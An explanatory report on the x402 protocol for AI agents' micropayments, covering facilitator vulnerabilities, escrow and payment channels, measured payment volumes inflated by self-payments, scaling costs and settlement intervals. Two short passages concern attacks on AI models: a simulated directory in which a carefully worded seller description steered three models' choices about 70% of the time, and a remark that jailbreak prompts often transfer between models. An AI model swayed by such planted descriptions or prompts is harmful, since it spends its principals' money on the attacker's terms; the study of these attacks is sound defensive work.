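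**Losses to the facilitator.** Because the facilitator pays the network fees, someone can waste its money by submitting payments that are worthless or bound to fail. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 15 facilitators let such payments through. One of the busiest facilitators also carried out instructions that a buyer had attached to a payment, which put its own funds at risk. Wang and colleagues recommend capping the fees for each payment and accepting only plain transfers.

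*Five Attacks* describes two problems that arise outside the payment itself. The first involves web caches, which keep copies of pages to speed up delivery. One live service allowed a cache to store paid answers and deliver them to people who hadn't paid. A seller can prevent this by marking such answers as private. The second problem is how agents choose sellers. When the researchers added one seller with a carefully worded description to a simulated directory, three AI models chose it about 70% of the time. No payment protocol can fix that choice, so the researchers want directories to check sellers' descriptions.

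In the simulations in *Five Attacks*, up to 5.18% of deliveries went unpaid because the blockchain later dropped the payment. This result mostly reflects the researchers' assumption that each payment had a 5% chance of being dropped. The tests of duplicate deliveries are stronger evidence because they used working services. In those tests, even giving 248 answers for the price of one cost the seller less than 25 cents, but a seller of expensive AI output could lose far more.

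### One price for work of unknown cost

A fixed-price seller must set its price before doing the work. This works for stored documents, but an AI model may use many hidden "thinking" tokens before giving a short answer. Ling and colleagues prove that no price based only on the visible answer can solve this problem.

Suppose the same visible answer can cost the seller anywhere from $0.002 to $0.018, depending on the hidden work. At a price *P*, a customer with an easy question pays *P*/0.002 times the seller's cost, while on a hard question the seller's cost is 0.018/*P* times the price. The product of these two ratios is always 9, so lowering one raises the other. The best compromise is to make both ratios equal to 3, the square root of 9, by charging $0.006, so that easy questions sell for three times their cost and hard ones for a third of theirs.

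In general, if there can be Θ hidden tokens for each visible one (8 in the example), at least one side faces a factor of √(1+Θ) or more. Providers hide those tokens, so Ling and colleagues took their estimates of Θ for real models from earlier research. The size of the problem is therefore less certain than its existence. They counted up to 2,835 services in the registry that might be exposed. Sellers can avoid the dilemma by charging for the hidden tokens, or reduce it by limiting how many each request may use.

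### Which faults have been fixed

By 6 February 2026, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six of the vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues reported, and had fixed some of them. The researchers kept most of the findings anonymous, so a seller can't tell from the study which facilitators remain exposed. One fault caused a Coinbase kit for Python to deliver before the payment had settled. It affects versions before 0.2.1, which suggests that a later release corrected it.

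On 6 March, the x402 project added a partial defence against duplicate deliveries on Solana. The software now stores a record of each in-progress payment for 120 seconds. Ling and colleagues propose a similar lock for Base and other Ethereum-style networks, but don't report that anyone has adopted it. None of the three studies reports a fix for the missing link between a payment and the item bought.

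The remedies seem to add little delay. Ling and colleagues built a facilitator and a seller with most of their proposed defences, which added 28 milliseconds to a typical one-second request. None of 500 attempted attacks succeeded, though with that many trials the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

### Refunds and escrow

Under the basic scheme, a refund is a new payment that the seller chooses to send. The blockchain can't force one, and returning $0.006 means paying another network fee. For tiny purchases, the agent may do better to stop buying from a seller that fails to deliver than to seek a refund.

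For larger purchases, the buyer can put the money in escrow, where a program on the blockchain holds it until the sale is complete. Coinbase and Shopify published an escrow design, the Commerce Payments Protocol, in 2025, and a project called x402r connects it to x402. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, explain its operations. If the agent bought the $12 report this way, they would work like this:

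- **Authorise:** the agent signs, and $12 moves from its address into escrow until a set deadline.
- **Capture:** an operator, the party that manages the escrow, pays the archive after delivery.
- **Void:** the operator returns the money if the sale falls through.
- **Reclaim:** if the deadline passes without a capture, the agent takes the money back without needing anyone's permission.
- **Refund:** after capture, the operator can return some or all of the $12 until a second deadline, using money from the archive or from itself.

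The operator can't send the $12 to an address of its choice, but it decides when the archive has earned the money. If it pays too early, the agent can no longer reclaim any of it and has to rely on a refund. Mohammadkhani and colleagues propose that the operator's software issue a signed receipt for each delivery. They concede that the receipt shows only what the seller's system reported, not that the buyer received anything useful.

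The escrow must also outlast the archive's delivery deadline by enough time for the operator to collect. Otherwise, the archive could deliver at the last moment and the agent could get both the report and its money back. The design therefore adds a safety margin for submitting the payment, getting it into a block, reaching finality and any difference between clocks. If these took 20, 5, 25 and 5 seconds, a delivery deadline of 3:10:00 would require the escrow to last until at least 3:10:55. This part of the design is new and has no test results yet. The designers work for XDC AI, which plans to act as the operator.

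Escrow needs at least two blockchain transactions, one to lock the money and one to release it. At the average fee Wang and colleagues found, the two together cost about a third of a cent, which is trivial next to the price of the report but more than half the price of a document.

### Who can stop or spoil a payment

Card payments depend on banks and card networks, and stablecoin payments depend on other companies, starting with the token's issuer. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the tokens at an address, and the GENIUS Act requires issuers to be able to do so under a lawful order. A seller may therefore be unable to spend a payment that is final on the blockchain. The token can also lose value. USDC briefly traded below 88 cents in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding $3.3 billion of Circle's reserves. It recovered within days, after the US government guaranteed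 the bank's deposits.

A facilitator can't change the amount or the recipient, but it can refuse a payment, delay it or wrongly report that it failed. Coinbase, for example, screens every payment for legal compliance. According to Ling and colleagues, three facilitators handled 71% of x402 payments in May 2026. Wang and colleagues found that over 93% of sellers used only one facilitator, so if that facilitator went down, most sellers would need to change their setup before they could collect payments again.

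Payments on Base and Arbitrum also depend on the single organisation that puts each blockchain's transactions in order. If its system stops, payments wait. Coinbase does this for Base, so a seller that uses Coinbase's facilitator there relies on Coinbase for both the facilitator and the ordering of transactions.

All of these payments also rely on digital signatures being impossible to forge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public but didn't name the algorithms, so it isn't known whether the weaknesses affect payment signatures.

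## How much do AI agents pay today, and what would larger volumes require?

Every x402 payment that settles leaves a public record on a blockchain, so outsiders can count these payments in a way they cannot count card purchases. By the autumn of 2026 the published totals ran well past 100 million. Most of those payments, however, moved money between wallets that appear to belong together. (A wallet here is a blockchain address and the secret key that controls it.)

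### Does the money leave the payer's group?

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, in the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The payments came from 491,587 addresses and went to 116,781.

The blockchain doesn't label x402 payments. A USDC transfer that one party signs and another submits looks the same whether it buys a document or tops up a trading account. The researchers therefore counted only signed transfers that came through 30 known facilitators. Counting every signed transfer would have added less than 3% to the number of payments but raised their total value to $772 million.

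They then had to separate purchases from payments people make to themselves. Investigators of crypto exchanges usually look for accounts that trade around the clock, repeat identical amounts and get their money from a single source. But a legitimate research agent also works through the night, pays $0.001 for one search after another, and draws its money from the same account as the firm's other agents.

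Ling and colleagues asked instead whether the money ever leaves the payer's group of linked wallets. It is normal for a firm to fund 300 agents from one wallet, but if the seller they pay sends the money back to that wallet, nobody outside the group has been paid. The researchers traced who had funded the paying wallets and where the main receiving wallets sent their money, grouped linked wallets, and sorted every payment by what they could prove from its record.

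| Category | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money circulates in a group that pays nobody else | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's group, or the payer belongs to no known group | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

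Nearly all of the fictitious payments came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other.

The largest internal group belongs to an operator called lnpay. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which received $415,765 and sent $408,848 back to the funder. The researchers classed the payments as internal rather than fictitious because the remaining $6,917 left the group.

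Ling and colleagues were cautious because a platform that manages wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern, using blockchain payments as internal bookkeeping for real sales. They claim only that lnpay's payments can't be counted as 31.6 million independent purchases, not that it has no customers. If they treat the payments of every group identified by shared funding alone as genuine, fictitious and internal payments together fall from 85.0% to 72.4% of the total.

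Independent demand could be as high as $20.3 million, which is everything that the researchers could not prove fictitious. The low estimate is $187,861, the unattributed money that went to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. Over the 280 days, that is a range of $671 to $72,000 a day, or what 17 to 1,800 copies of the research agent would spend. The range is wide mainly because most of the unattributed money went to addresses that nobody can identify, some of which may belong to private services that never joined the catalogue. Even the $187,861 may not all be independent, since a seller could have paid itself from a wallet that the researchers failed to link to it.

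Ling and colleagues tried to classify the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people judged 500 payers by hand, and the researchers trained statistical models on the 438 clear cases. The models classified 88% of the unattributed payers as manufactured. The researchers left this result out of their limits because the judges may have mistaken ordinary agents for fakes.

The time of day was a more useful clue. Wallets that paid advertised services were much busier at some hours than at others, while the activity of fictitious and internal payers hardly varied. Software that works for people tends to follow their working day. But an agent on a fixed schedule could also be equally active at all hours, so steady timing alone doesn't prove that a payer is fictitious or internal.

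The market also has few active sellers. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 offers payable on Base, but these shared only 811 receiving addresses, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

### Why fake payments cost so little

Since the facilitator usually pays the blockchain's fee, an operator can send the same dollars in a circle millions of times and keep nearly all of them. From a sample of receipts, Ling and colleagues estimate an average fee of about a quarter of a cent. At that rate, reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,583 in fees, which the facilitators would pay. Fees vary by day, so the researchers give a range of $96,000 to $554,000. A second sample, weighted by each facilitator's monthly number of payments, gave an estimate of $142,996.

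Services and token promoters can also gain from high transaction counts. The public index x402scan ranks services by completed transactions, and the promoters of several crypto tokens cite transaction counts as a sign of success.

On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator, Coinbase, began to charge for each payment, and the daily number of payments fell by about 684,000, the largest sustained fall in the period. Some of the biggest groups were winding down in the same weeks, so the fee can't explain the whole drop. But it would matter to an operator like lnpay, whose 31.6 million payments would cost about $31,600 at Coinbase's price of $0.001 each, more than four times the money that did not come back.

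The earlier boom had also come from fewer payers, whereas a market that was gaining customers would normally have more payers making fewer payments each. Between October and December 2025, the number of active paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while monthly payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920.

### How many of the payers are agents?

A payment between strangers may still come from a script that runs every hour rather than from an agent. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs tried to separate the two. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, starts from 198.9 million settlements worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He removes addresses that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which leaves $25.6 million.

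Hodge applies two tests. The looser one accepts any payer whose payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter one also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. Payers who pass the looser test account for roughly $1.9 million (7.5%) of the $25.6 million, and those who pass the stricter one account for roughly $154,000 (0.6%). TRM estimates that agents moved only $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026, which is about what four to nine copies of the research agent would spend.

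The requirement for varied amounts strongly affects the result, and Hodge says it may exclude real agents. Many agents have a single purpose and repeatedly pay one service the same price. If the research agent bought only $0.001 searches, TRM would classify it as a script. If it bought both searches and documents, it would pass the looser test, but it would still fail the stricter one if it bought from only one data seller and joined no register.

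TRM's screens may also miss manufactured payments, since an operator with 337 wallets can easily meet a minimum of ten buyers. The $25.6 million therefore doesn't measure independent trade, and TRM's range can be too high or too low.

### Chainalysis's more favourable reading

Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis firm, thinks the market is maturing quickly. According to Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, the firm counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September 2026 in its report of 14 October. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, gives the evidence for the firm's optimism. In late 2025, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after it first received money. By the third quarter of 2026, that wait had shrunk to 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another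 deposit within 30 days, up from roughly 71% a year earlier. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, expects growth to be exponential.

These changes could mean that developers are giving agents a budget and topping it up as work continues, or that more operators are running fleets like lnpay's, where a funder fills new wallets and immediately starts using them. Neither measure tracks the money after the seller receives it, so neither can distinguish between these explanations.

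The firm's own figures also show that a single average is a poor guide to payment size. More than 87% of the payments it counted were for less than ten cents. Yet Roy reports in *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value in an earlier Chainalysis analysis.

### Why the totals differ

The analysts disagree partly because they count different things.

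| Source | Period | Where | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| TRM Labs (Hodge) | From May 2025, published September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Chainalysis | To September 2026 | Base | 138.5 million | Not in the news accounts |
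| Bitquery | August 2026 only | Five blockchains, without Solana | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Bitquery's total value is so large because the data company counted every USDC payment of the signed kind that x402 uses, whoever submitted it. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports that 88% of the money went through one program that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. Most of the payments were tiny and came from two loops. In one, a single wallet on Base had paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days. In the other, a few hundred wallets on Polygon made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent. Bitquery attributes about 2.2 million payments a month to everyone else, across thousands of buyers and sellers, which is fewer than four copies of the research agent would make.

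Visa and its partner Artemis excluded the fake and test payments they could identify. They were probably less strict than Ling and colleagues, who found only 20.5 million unattributed payments on Base in a count that ended two months later. Visa says the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give an average of 14 cents. The typical payment may well be a fraction of a cent, with a few large ones raising the mean.

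The Chainalysis count is hard to reconcile with the others. It exceeds the total that Ling and colleagues reached in June by less than two million, but Bitquery counted 9.7 million signed payments on Base in August alone. Chainalysis must be using a narrower counting rule, which the news accounts don't explain.

Estimates of agent payments in a single month depend heavily on which payments are counted. Bloomberg reported $24 million in 30 days earlier in 2026, according to Bloomingbit's *a16z*. Noah Levine of a16z Crypto, the blockchain arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found about $3 million on the blockchains, and $1.6 million after removing payments that people appeared to make to themselves. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* calls most of the circulating figures noise. The firm invests in this industry and would gain from a high number, so its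 low estimate is more believable.

Some customers are genuine. a16z crypto mentions Firecrawl, which extracts text from web pages for $0.01 a query, and sales teams whose agents look up business contacts for a few cents. According to Bitquery, about 1,300 sellers on Base took ten or more payments in July, and roughly three quarters were still trading in August. But the median seller on Base collected only $2.50 that month.

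### Payments that nobody outside can count

Blockchain data leaves out most of the ways an agent can spend. The payments consultancy Flagship Advisory Partners (2026) wrote in January that data on agents' payments was not available, and guessed that the sums were negligible. The card networks have since released scattered estimates, including the 0.4% of online purchases that Mastercard cited in July, but no regular counts. They could count payments made with their new agent tokens, which identify the payer as an agent. But an agent that types a virtual card number into an ordinary checkout page looks like any other customer, even to the network.

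Available data cover only some of the payments made under MPP, the protocol of Stripe and Tempo. Visa reports about $25,000 over 115,000 transactions in the first weeks after MPP's launch in March 2026. The data company Dune covers only MPP payments that settle on Tempo's blockchain, which excludes card payments, and it records each settlement as one row, even if the settlement covers a thousand requests. Dune also labels all its agent payments as business commerce with "high" confidence, which is hard to defend given the findings of Ling and colleagues.

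The largest gap in the data is spending by agents that never make payments themselves. When the research agent calls an AI model with the firm's API key, the charge goes on the firm's monthly bill. The provider knows how many tokens it sold, but often can't tell whether an agent, a script or a person used them.

### Compared with a cloud bill

Company revenue gives a rough idea of how much money passes through metered accounts. Amazon reported sales of $107.6 billion for AWS in 2024, or about $12 million an hour. At that rate, AWS took less than four hours to bring in as much as all the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues found over 280 days, including fictitious ones. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, or about $38 million a day. Both figures are old, and newer ones would probably show a wider gap.

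Not all of this spending is initiated by machines. AWS customers commit in advance to part of their use, and people pay Anthropic for subscriptions and type many of the requests themselves. But if software initiated only 1% of AWS's 2024 sales without a person's approval, that would still be over $1 billion, about 19 times the yearly rate of x402 payments in the Base count.

A thief with a stolen Gemini key ran up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours, more than TRM estimates agents spend through x402 in seven months. Almost all the money that machines spend on their own still seems to go through metered accounts, where the seller knows the customer and sends a bill. Hidden card purchases by agents would have to be enormous to change that, and Visa's chief executive expects the company's agent business to stay very small for at least the next year.

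### A million research agents

The total value of agents' payments could grow a great deal without causing problems, but the number of purchases would be harder to handle. A million agents like the research agent would spend $40 million a day, or $14.6 billion a year, which is close to Anthropic's revenue rate in February. They would make 20 billion purchases a day, which is 231,000 a second if spread evenly over the day and 694,000 a second if all made in the same eight hours.

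x402 has never been near that level. Its busiest week of 2026 up to August began on the 17th of that month, when Cryptopolitan (2026) reported 8.7 million transfers worth $367,950. That is about 14 a second. The next table converts this and other rates into the number of research agents that each could serve.

| System | Rate per second | Research agents served |
|---|---|---|
| x402, busiest week of 2026 to August | 14 payments | 62 |
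| Stripe's standard interface for usage events | 1,000 records | 4,320 |
| Visa, average over a year | 8,900 payments | 38,000 |
| Base, at one billion units of gas | 11,600 payments | 50,000 |
| Visa's advertised capacity | 65,000 messages | 281,000 |
| Stripe's fast interface, by arrangement | 200,000 records | 864,000 |
| Firebase, during Milkie Way's accident | 16.7 million reads | 72 million |

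The Visa average is based on the 281 billion transactions the company processed in a year. A million research agents would make 26 times as many. Visa has advertised that its network can handle more than 65,000 messages a second. That figure is a better guide to the network's limits than the average, but at that rate more than 70% of the agents' purchases would still be left waiting.

Base can process a limited number of payments because each one requires computing work, which Ethereum-style networks measure in units called gas. Ling and colleagues found that an x402 payment uses 86,288 units on average. A million research agents would need about 20 billion units a second. Base's developers have talked of one billion a second as a long-term goal. Even at that rate, and carrying only x402 payments, the network could serve only about one in twenty of those agents.

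Solana would not solve the problem either. Fireblocks notes that x402's share of Solana's ordinary transactions passed 1% in late 2025. A hundredfold increase would have matched all the ordinary traffic Solana carried then, and a million research agents would need about 16,000 times the volume of x402's busiest week.

Fees would be as serious an obstacle as speed. At a quarter of a cent each, 600 billion payments a month would cost about $1.6 billion to submit, more than the $1.2 billion the agents spent. The lower estimate from Ling and colleagues would still bring the total to over $600 million. Bitquery's August figures fall in between, since network fees took about a fifth of the median payment on Base. These sums assume that fees stay the same, but they could rise because users of a full blockchain bid against each other for space.

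The last two rows of the table cover records of use, not payments. Stripe's fast interface could record use almost as fast as a million research agents would make purchases. Firebase counted Milkie Way's database reads at 72 times that purchase rate, and Google later billed for them, very likely after adding them up as they came in. So cloud providers can already meter far more activity than a million agents would produce. No network today can settle each of those purchases separately, which is a reason to group them before any money moves.

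### Work that grows with the number of payments

Some costs of running a payment system depend on the amount of money paid. For example, losses from a failed seller depend on how much it owed. Other costs depend on the number of payments, which have to be checked, recorded and occasionally refunded. If people spent the same $40 million a day in purchases of $80, they would make 500,000 payments. The agents would make 40,000 times as many, each worth a fifth of a cent.

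**Fraud checks.** Banks and payment companies look for payments that are unusually large or unusually frequent. Hodge observes that agents' payments fall "below nearly every value threshold and above nearly every count threshold". US rules, for example, require transfers of $3,000 or more to include details of the sender and recipient. The research agent spends less than that in two months. But if a monitoring system flags any account that makes more than 100 payments a day, the agent will trigger it in just over seven minutes. A million such agents would trigger a million false alarms a day.

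Raising the count threshold to 20,000 would stop the alarms but also let a thief or money launderer make 20,000 payments a day unnoticed. Comparing each agent with its own past activity, as the cloud providers' anomaly detection does, would make more sense.

A bank can hold a suspicious transfer and call the customer. Hodge notes that x402 has no step for human review between the agent signing a payment and the facilitator submitting it, so even a correct alarm can't reach a person in time to stop the payment. A facilitator could add a delay, but the agent would probably give up on the request or send it again.

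**Sanctions checks.** US sanctions have no minimum amount, so a $0.002 payment to a forbidden recipient is as much a violation as a $2,000 one. With two addresses to check for each payment, a million agents would require 40 billion checks a day. A computer can do this easily, since each check only involves looking up an address in a list. It could also store the results for sellers that an agent uses often, provided it checks them again whenever the list changes. Matching the names of owners is slower and produces false matches that a person has to examine. One false match per million payments would mean 20,000 cases a day. If each took five minutes, about 200 people would have to work full-time examining purchases worth $40 in total.

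**Ledger entries.** Ordinary bookkeeping records each payment twice, once for the account that pays and once for the account that receives. Twenty billion payments a day would therefore create 40 billion entries in one set of books, and the buyer, the seller and the facilitator may each keep their own. At 500 bytes a payment, the agents would produce 10 terabytes of records a day. Storing five years of these records would cost less than $400,000 a month at typical cloud prices of around two cents per gigabyte a month. Updating the accounts is harder than storing the records. If a popular seller receives 50,000 payments a second, its balance has to change 50,000 times a second, and no update may overwrite another.

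**Reconciliation.** Somebody also has to compare these records and explain the differences. A mismatch in one payment out of a million would again give 20,000 cases a day, worth $40 altogether. Unlike with sanctions, it makes sense to write off small differences automatically, but the software has to keep a running total for each seller. A dishonest seller that added 1% to every bill would take $400,000 a day from a million agents, even though no single error would exceed a few thousandths of a cent.

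Bitquery found 70 refunds among about 168,000 completed payments in the escrow system for merchants on Base, or roughly 4 in 10,000. At that rate, the agents would be due more than eight million refunds a day. The average refund would be a fifth of a cent, less than the quarter of a cent that Ling and colleagues estimate it would cost to send. The escrow payments averaged more than $30, so the refund rate may not apply to searches and documents. Buyers of very cheap items might request refunds less often because the amounts are so small, or more often because software can request them for free.

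One complaint may also require several refunds, because Visa expects agents to pay other agents in chains. If the data seller's agent had bought the $0.006 document from a publisher for $0.004, and the file was empty, the complaint would lead to two refunds, each with its own fee, sanctions check and pair of ledger entries.

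## How often should an agent's payments be settled?

Ling and colleagues estimated an average blockchain fee of about $0.0026. At that rate, settling each of the research agent's 20,000 daily requests separately would cost $52 a day in fees on $40 of purchases, whoever pays the fees.

Settling less often saves fees, but the seller waits longer for its money and may never get it. A monthly bill costs very little to collect but leaves up to $1,200 unpaid. The best interval balances the fees saved against the delay and risk to the seller, and a short calculation can estimate it.

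### Balancing fees against unpaid debt

Suppose the agent pays after use, every *T* days, and each settlement costs a fixed fee *f*. The fees then average *f*/*T* a day. If the agent spends *v* dollars a day, its debt climbs from zero to *vT* before each settlement, so the average debt is *vT*/2. Let *r* be the daily cost to the seller of each unpaid dollar. The total cost per day is:

*f*/*T* + *rvT*/2

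A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −*f*/*T*² + *rv*/2, equals zero, which gives:

*T* = √(2*f*/(*rv*))

At that interval, the fees equal the cost of the debt. Shops can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock, with the delivery charge in place of the settlement fee.

The cost *r* includes both interest and the risk of default. If there is a 0.1% chance each day that the buyer disappears without paying, the seller loses 0.1% of the average debt per day in the long run. The figures below assume *r* is 0.1% a day, or about 37% a year. This is far above normal interest rates, so it mostly reflects the risk of lending to a buyer the seller hardly knows.

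For the research agent, *v* is $40. A card's fixed fee of $0.30 gives an interval of √15 days, or about 3.9. The $0.0026 blockchain fee gives 0.36 days, or about 8.7 hours. The table leaves out the card's percentage fee, which is the same at every interval.

| Settlement interval | Most unpaid at once | Daily cost with a $0.30 fee | Daily cost with a $0.0026 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | $0.002 | $6,000 | $52 |
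| One hour | $1.67 | $7.20 | $0.063 |
| 8.7 hours | $14.42 | $0.84 | $0.014 |
| One day | $40 | $0.32 | $0.023 |
| 3.9 days | $155 | $0.155 | $0.078 |
| 30 days | $1,200 | $0.61 | $0.60 |

The seller doesn't need to know *r* precisely. If its estimate is four times too high, it settles twice as often as it should, which raises the total cost by only 25%.

For a customer that is almost certain to pay, *r* might be just the interest, say 5% a year. The best interval for card payments is then about ten days, and waiting a month costs only 3.5 cents a day more. Billing monthly could easily save a company that much in processing and checking payments, so the cloud providers' monthly invoices to large customers make sense.

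Spreading the purchases over many sellers makes settlement more expensive. If 200 sellers each sold the agent $0.20 of data a day, the best interval between card charges would be 55 days, and each charge would be about $11. The combined daily cost would rise from 15 cents to $2.19. On a blockchain, the agent would settle about $1 with each seller every five days, and the combined daily cost would rise from 1.4 cents to 20 cents.

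A seller will choose the best interval only if it pays the fee itself. If a facilitator covers the fee, *f* is zero for the seller, so it loses nothing by settling every request. Coinbase's charge of $0.001 per transaction would instead lead the data seller to settle about every 5.4 hours. This is a little more often than the full network fee would justify, but far better than settling 20,000 times a day.

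### Surges, minimum charges, disputes and shared failures

The formula assumes that the agent spends steadily. If the faulty agent from the earlier example spent $2,000 a day and the seller still settled every 3.9 days, the debt would reach about $7,700 instead of $155. The seller can avoid this by settling when the debt reaches a set amount. With a threshold of $155, it would charge the faulty agent's card after less than two hours and could stop delivering if the bank refused the charge. Google's $100 billing threshold works the same way.

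Minimum charges rarely affect a regular customer. The research agent's best card charge of $155 and best blockchain payment of $14.42 are well above Stripe's minimums of $0.50 for cards and one cent for stablecoins. But an agent that buys five searches and never comes back owes half a cent, which the seller can't collect through Stripe by either method.

Disputes can justify a longer interval. The seller can correct an unpaid charge by editing its records, but after a stablecoin payment settles, the seller has to send a second payment to return the money. The formula counts unpaid debt only as a cost, but the debt also gives the buyer some protection against bad service.

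The formula also ignores the risk that many customers will fail to pay at once. A seller with 1,000 customers like the research agent, all charged every 3.9 days, has about $77,000 outstanding on average. At a daily default rate of 0.1%, an average of one customer defaults each day, and the seller loses about $77. If all 1,000 agents used the same wallet company and that company failed, the seller could lose all $77,000 in one day.

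The average loss could be the same in both cases, but the second might put the seller out of business. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about this kind of event: different AI models tend to fail in similar ways. For example, prompts that get around one model's safety rules often work on others. A seller can protect itself by limiting the total credit it gives to customers that rely on the same model or wallet company, or by asking for a deposit.

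### Charging up to a maximum

x402 has a fixed-price scheme and one called "upto", in which the buyer signs for a maximum and the seller charges for what the buyer used. In an example from Base, the buyer approves up to $0.10 and the seller charges $0.04. In its guide, Base tells sellers to check the signature before delivering and to decide in advance what they will charge for failed or partial work.

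A seller of AI answers can use this scheme to charge for hidden tokens. It advertises a maximum price, say $0.018, and charges less for easy questions. But the buyer can't count the hidden tokens, so it can't tell whether a seller that always charges the maximum is being honest.

The scheme doesn't reduce the number of settlements. According to Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*, every accepted "upto" payment takes one blockchain transaction, just like a fixed-price payment. The research agent would still make 20,000 transactions a day.

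### One payment channel, from deposit to refund

In May 2026, the x402 project added batch settlement for buyers that make many small purchases from one seller (d'Argent, Roscoe and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement*). Batch settlement uses payment channels. The buyer locks a deposit on a blockchain and, with each request, signs a voucher for the running total that the seller may collect. Each total includes all the earlier amounts, so the seller needs to keep only the latest voucher.

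Suppose the research agent opens a channel with the data seller at 9:00 and deposits $40. The seller uses the intervals from the sample code in x402's *Batch Settlement*.

1. **Deposit, 9:00.** The agent signs a transfer, and the facilitator submits it. The $40 moves into escrow, under the control of a program on the blockchain.
2. **Vouchers, from 9:00.** The agent asks for a search and signs a voucher for $0.006, the most that any one request can cost. The seller checks the signature, delivers the results and records a charge of $0.001. The next voucher allows a running total of $0.007. None of this requires a blockchain transaction.
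3. **Claim, 9:01.** Every 60 seconds, the seller submits its latest vouchers. The escrow program records that about 3 cents of the deposit now belongs to the seller. The same transaction can include vouchers from up to 100 customers.
4. **Settlement, 9:05.** Every 300 seconds, the program pays the seller everything it has claimed, which comes to about 14 cents from this agent.
5. **Refund, after 17:00.** The agent stops work at 17:00, having spent $13.33. The seller's software checks for idle channels every hour. It claims the last voucher and has the program return the other $26.67.

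The risk passes between the two sides several times:

| Stage | Who could lose money | How much |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has signed a voucher but received nothing | Buyer | Up to $0.006 |
| The seller has delivered but not claimed | Seller, if the buyer withdraws first | About 3 cents |
| The seller has claimed but not received the money | Seller, if the escrow program or the token fails | Up to about 14 cents |
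| The money is in escrow and unspent | Buyer, if the escrow program or the token fails, or a thief gets its key | Up to $40 |

The seller can claim more than it recorded, up to the maximum the buyer signed for. For a $0.001 search with a $0.006 maximum, it could overcharge the agent by at most $0.005. The agent could see the overcharge and stop buying.

The deposit in this example is much larger than the default. By default, x402's software deposits five times the maximum price of one request, which here would be 3 cents, enough for about 65 seconds of work. The agent would have to top up the channel 1,333 times a day, at a network cost of about $3.47 if each deposit cost as much as an ordinary payment. A deposit that small makes sense for an agent trying out an unfamiliar seller, but not for one that makes 20,000 requests a day.

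### Claiming before the buyer can withdraw

The buyer can ask the escrow program for a withdrawal without the seller's consent, so it can recover its deposit even if the seller disappears. It must then wait, for one day (86,400 seconds) in x402's sample code.

The seller needs this delay because the escrow program has no record of a voucher until the seller submits it. Cantina's *Coinbase*, a security review of the escrow program, gives an example with the shortest delay allowed, 15 minutes. A buyer deposits $100, signs a voucher for $80 and receives the service. The buyer immediately requests a withdrawal, and at that point the program has recorded no claims against the $100. If the seller's system is offline for the next 15 minutes, the buyer takes back the whole deposit. When the seller later submits the voucher, the program rejects it because no money is left.

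A seller that claims in time gets its money, because the buyer can then withdraw only what remains. With the sample settings, the data seller tries to claim 1,440 times during the one-day delay, so it would lose money only if its claims failed all day and nobody noticed. Cantina recommends delays of hours or days for valuable channels, and software that watches for withdrawal requests. It also suggests letting sellers register a voucher cheaply on the blockchain without claiming the money.

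The data seller doesn't need to claim every minute. The sample settings produce 1,728 transactions a day, counting both claims and settlements. At Coinbase's price, that would cost $1.73 a day for a single customer, or less than 2 cents each if 100 customers shared the transactions. If the seller claimed every 8.7 hours instead, it would make about three claims a day and still have 15 hours to fix a fault before a withdrawal went through. The deposit also makes default less likely, so *r* is lower and the best interval is longer. For a channel, the withdrawal delay may limit the interval more than the formula does.

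Cantina found other risks that a longer delay doesn't remove. Vouchers never expire, so if a buyer signs for $200 and the seller claims only $50, the seller can still claim the other $150 from money the buyer adds months later. A thief who steals the buyer's key can sign a voucher for an unlimited amount, valid against every future deposit in that channel. The buyer's only remedy is to empty the channel and open a new one. Coinbase acknowledged this finding, so buyers should keep each voucher close to what they owe.

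The escrow program also cannot send money to a different address, so if the stablecoin's issuer blocks the buyer's or the seller's address, the money due to that party stays in the program. Blocking one seller freezes the payouts from all its channels.

A seller can also lose money by losing its records. According to x402, a server that keeps vouchers only in memory will lose them when it restarts. A seller that lost its latest voucher would lose everything it had earned since its last claim, which is 3 cents if it claims every minute, whereas a cloud provider that lost one usage event would miss only that charge.

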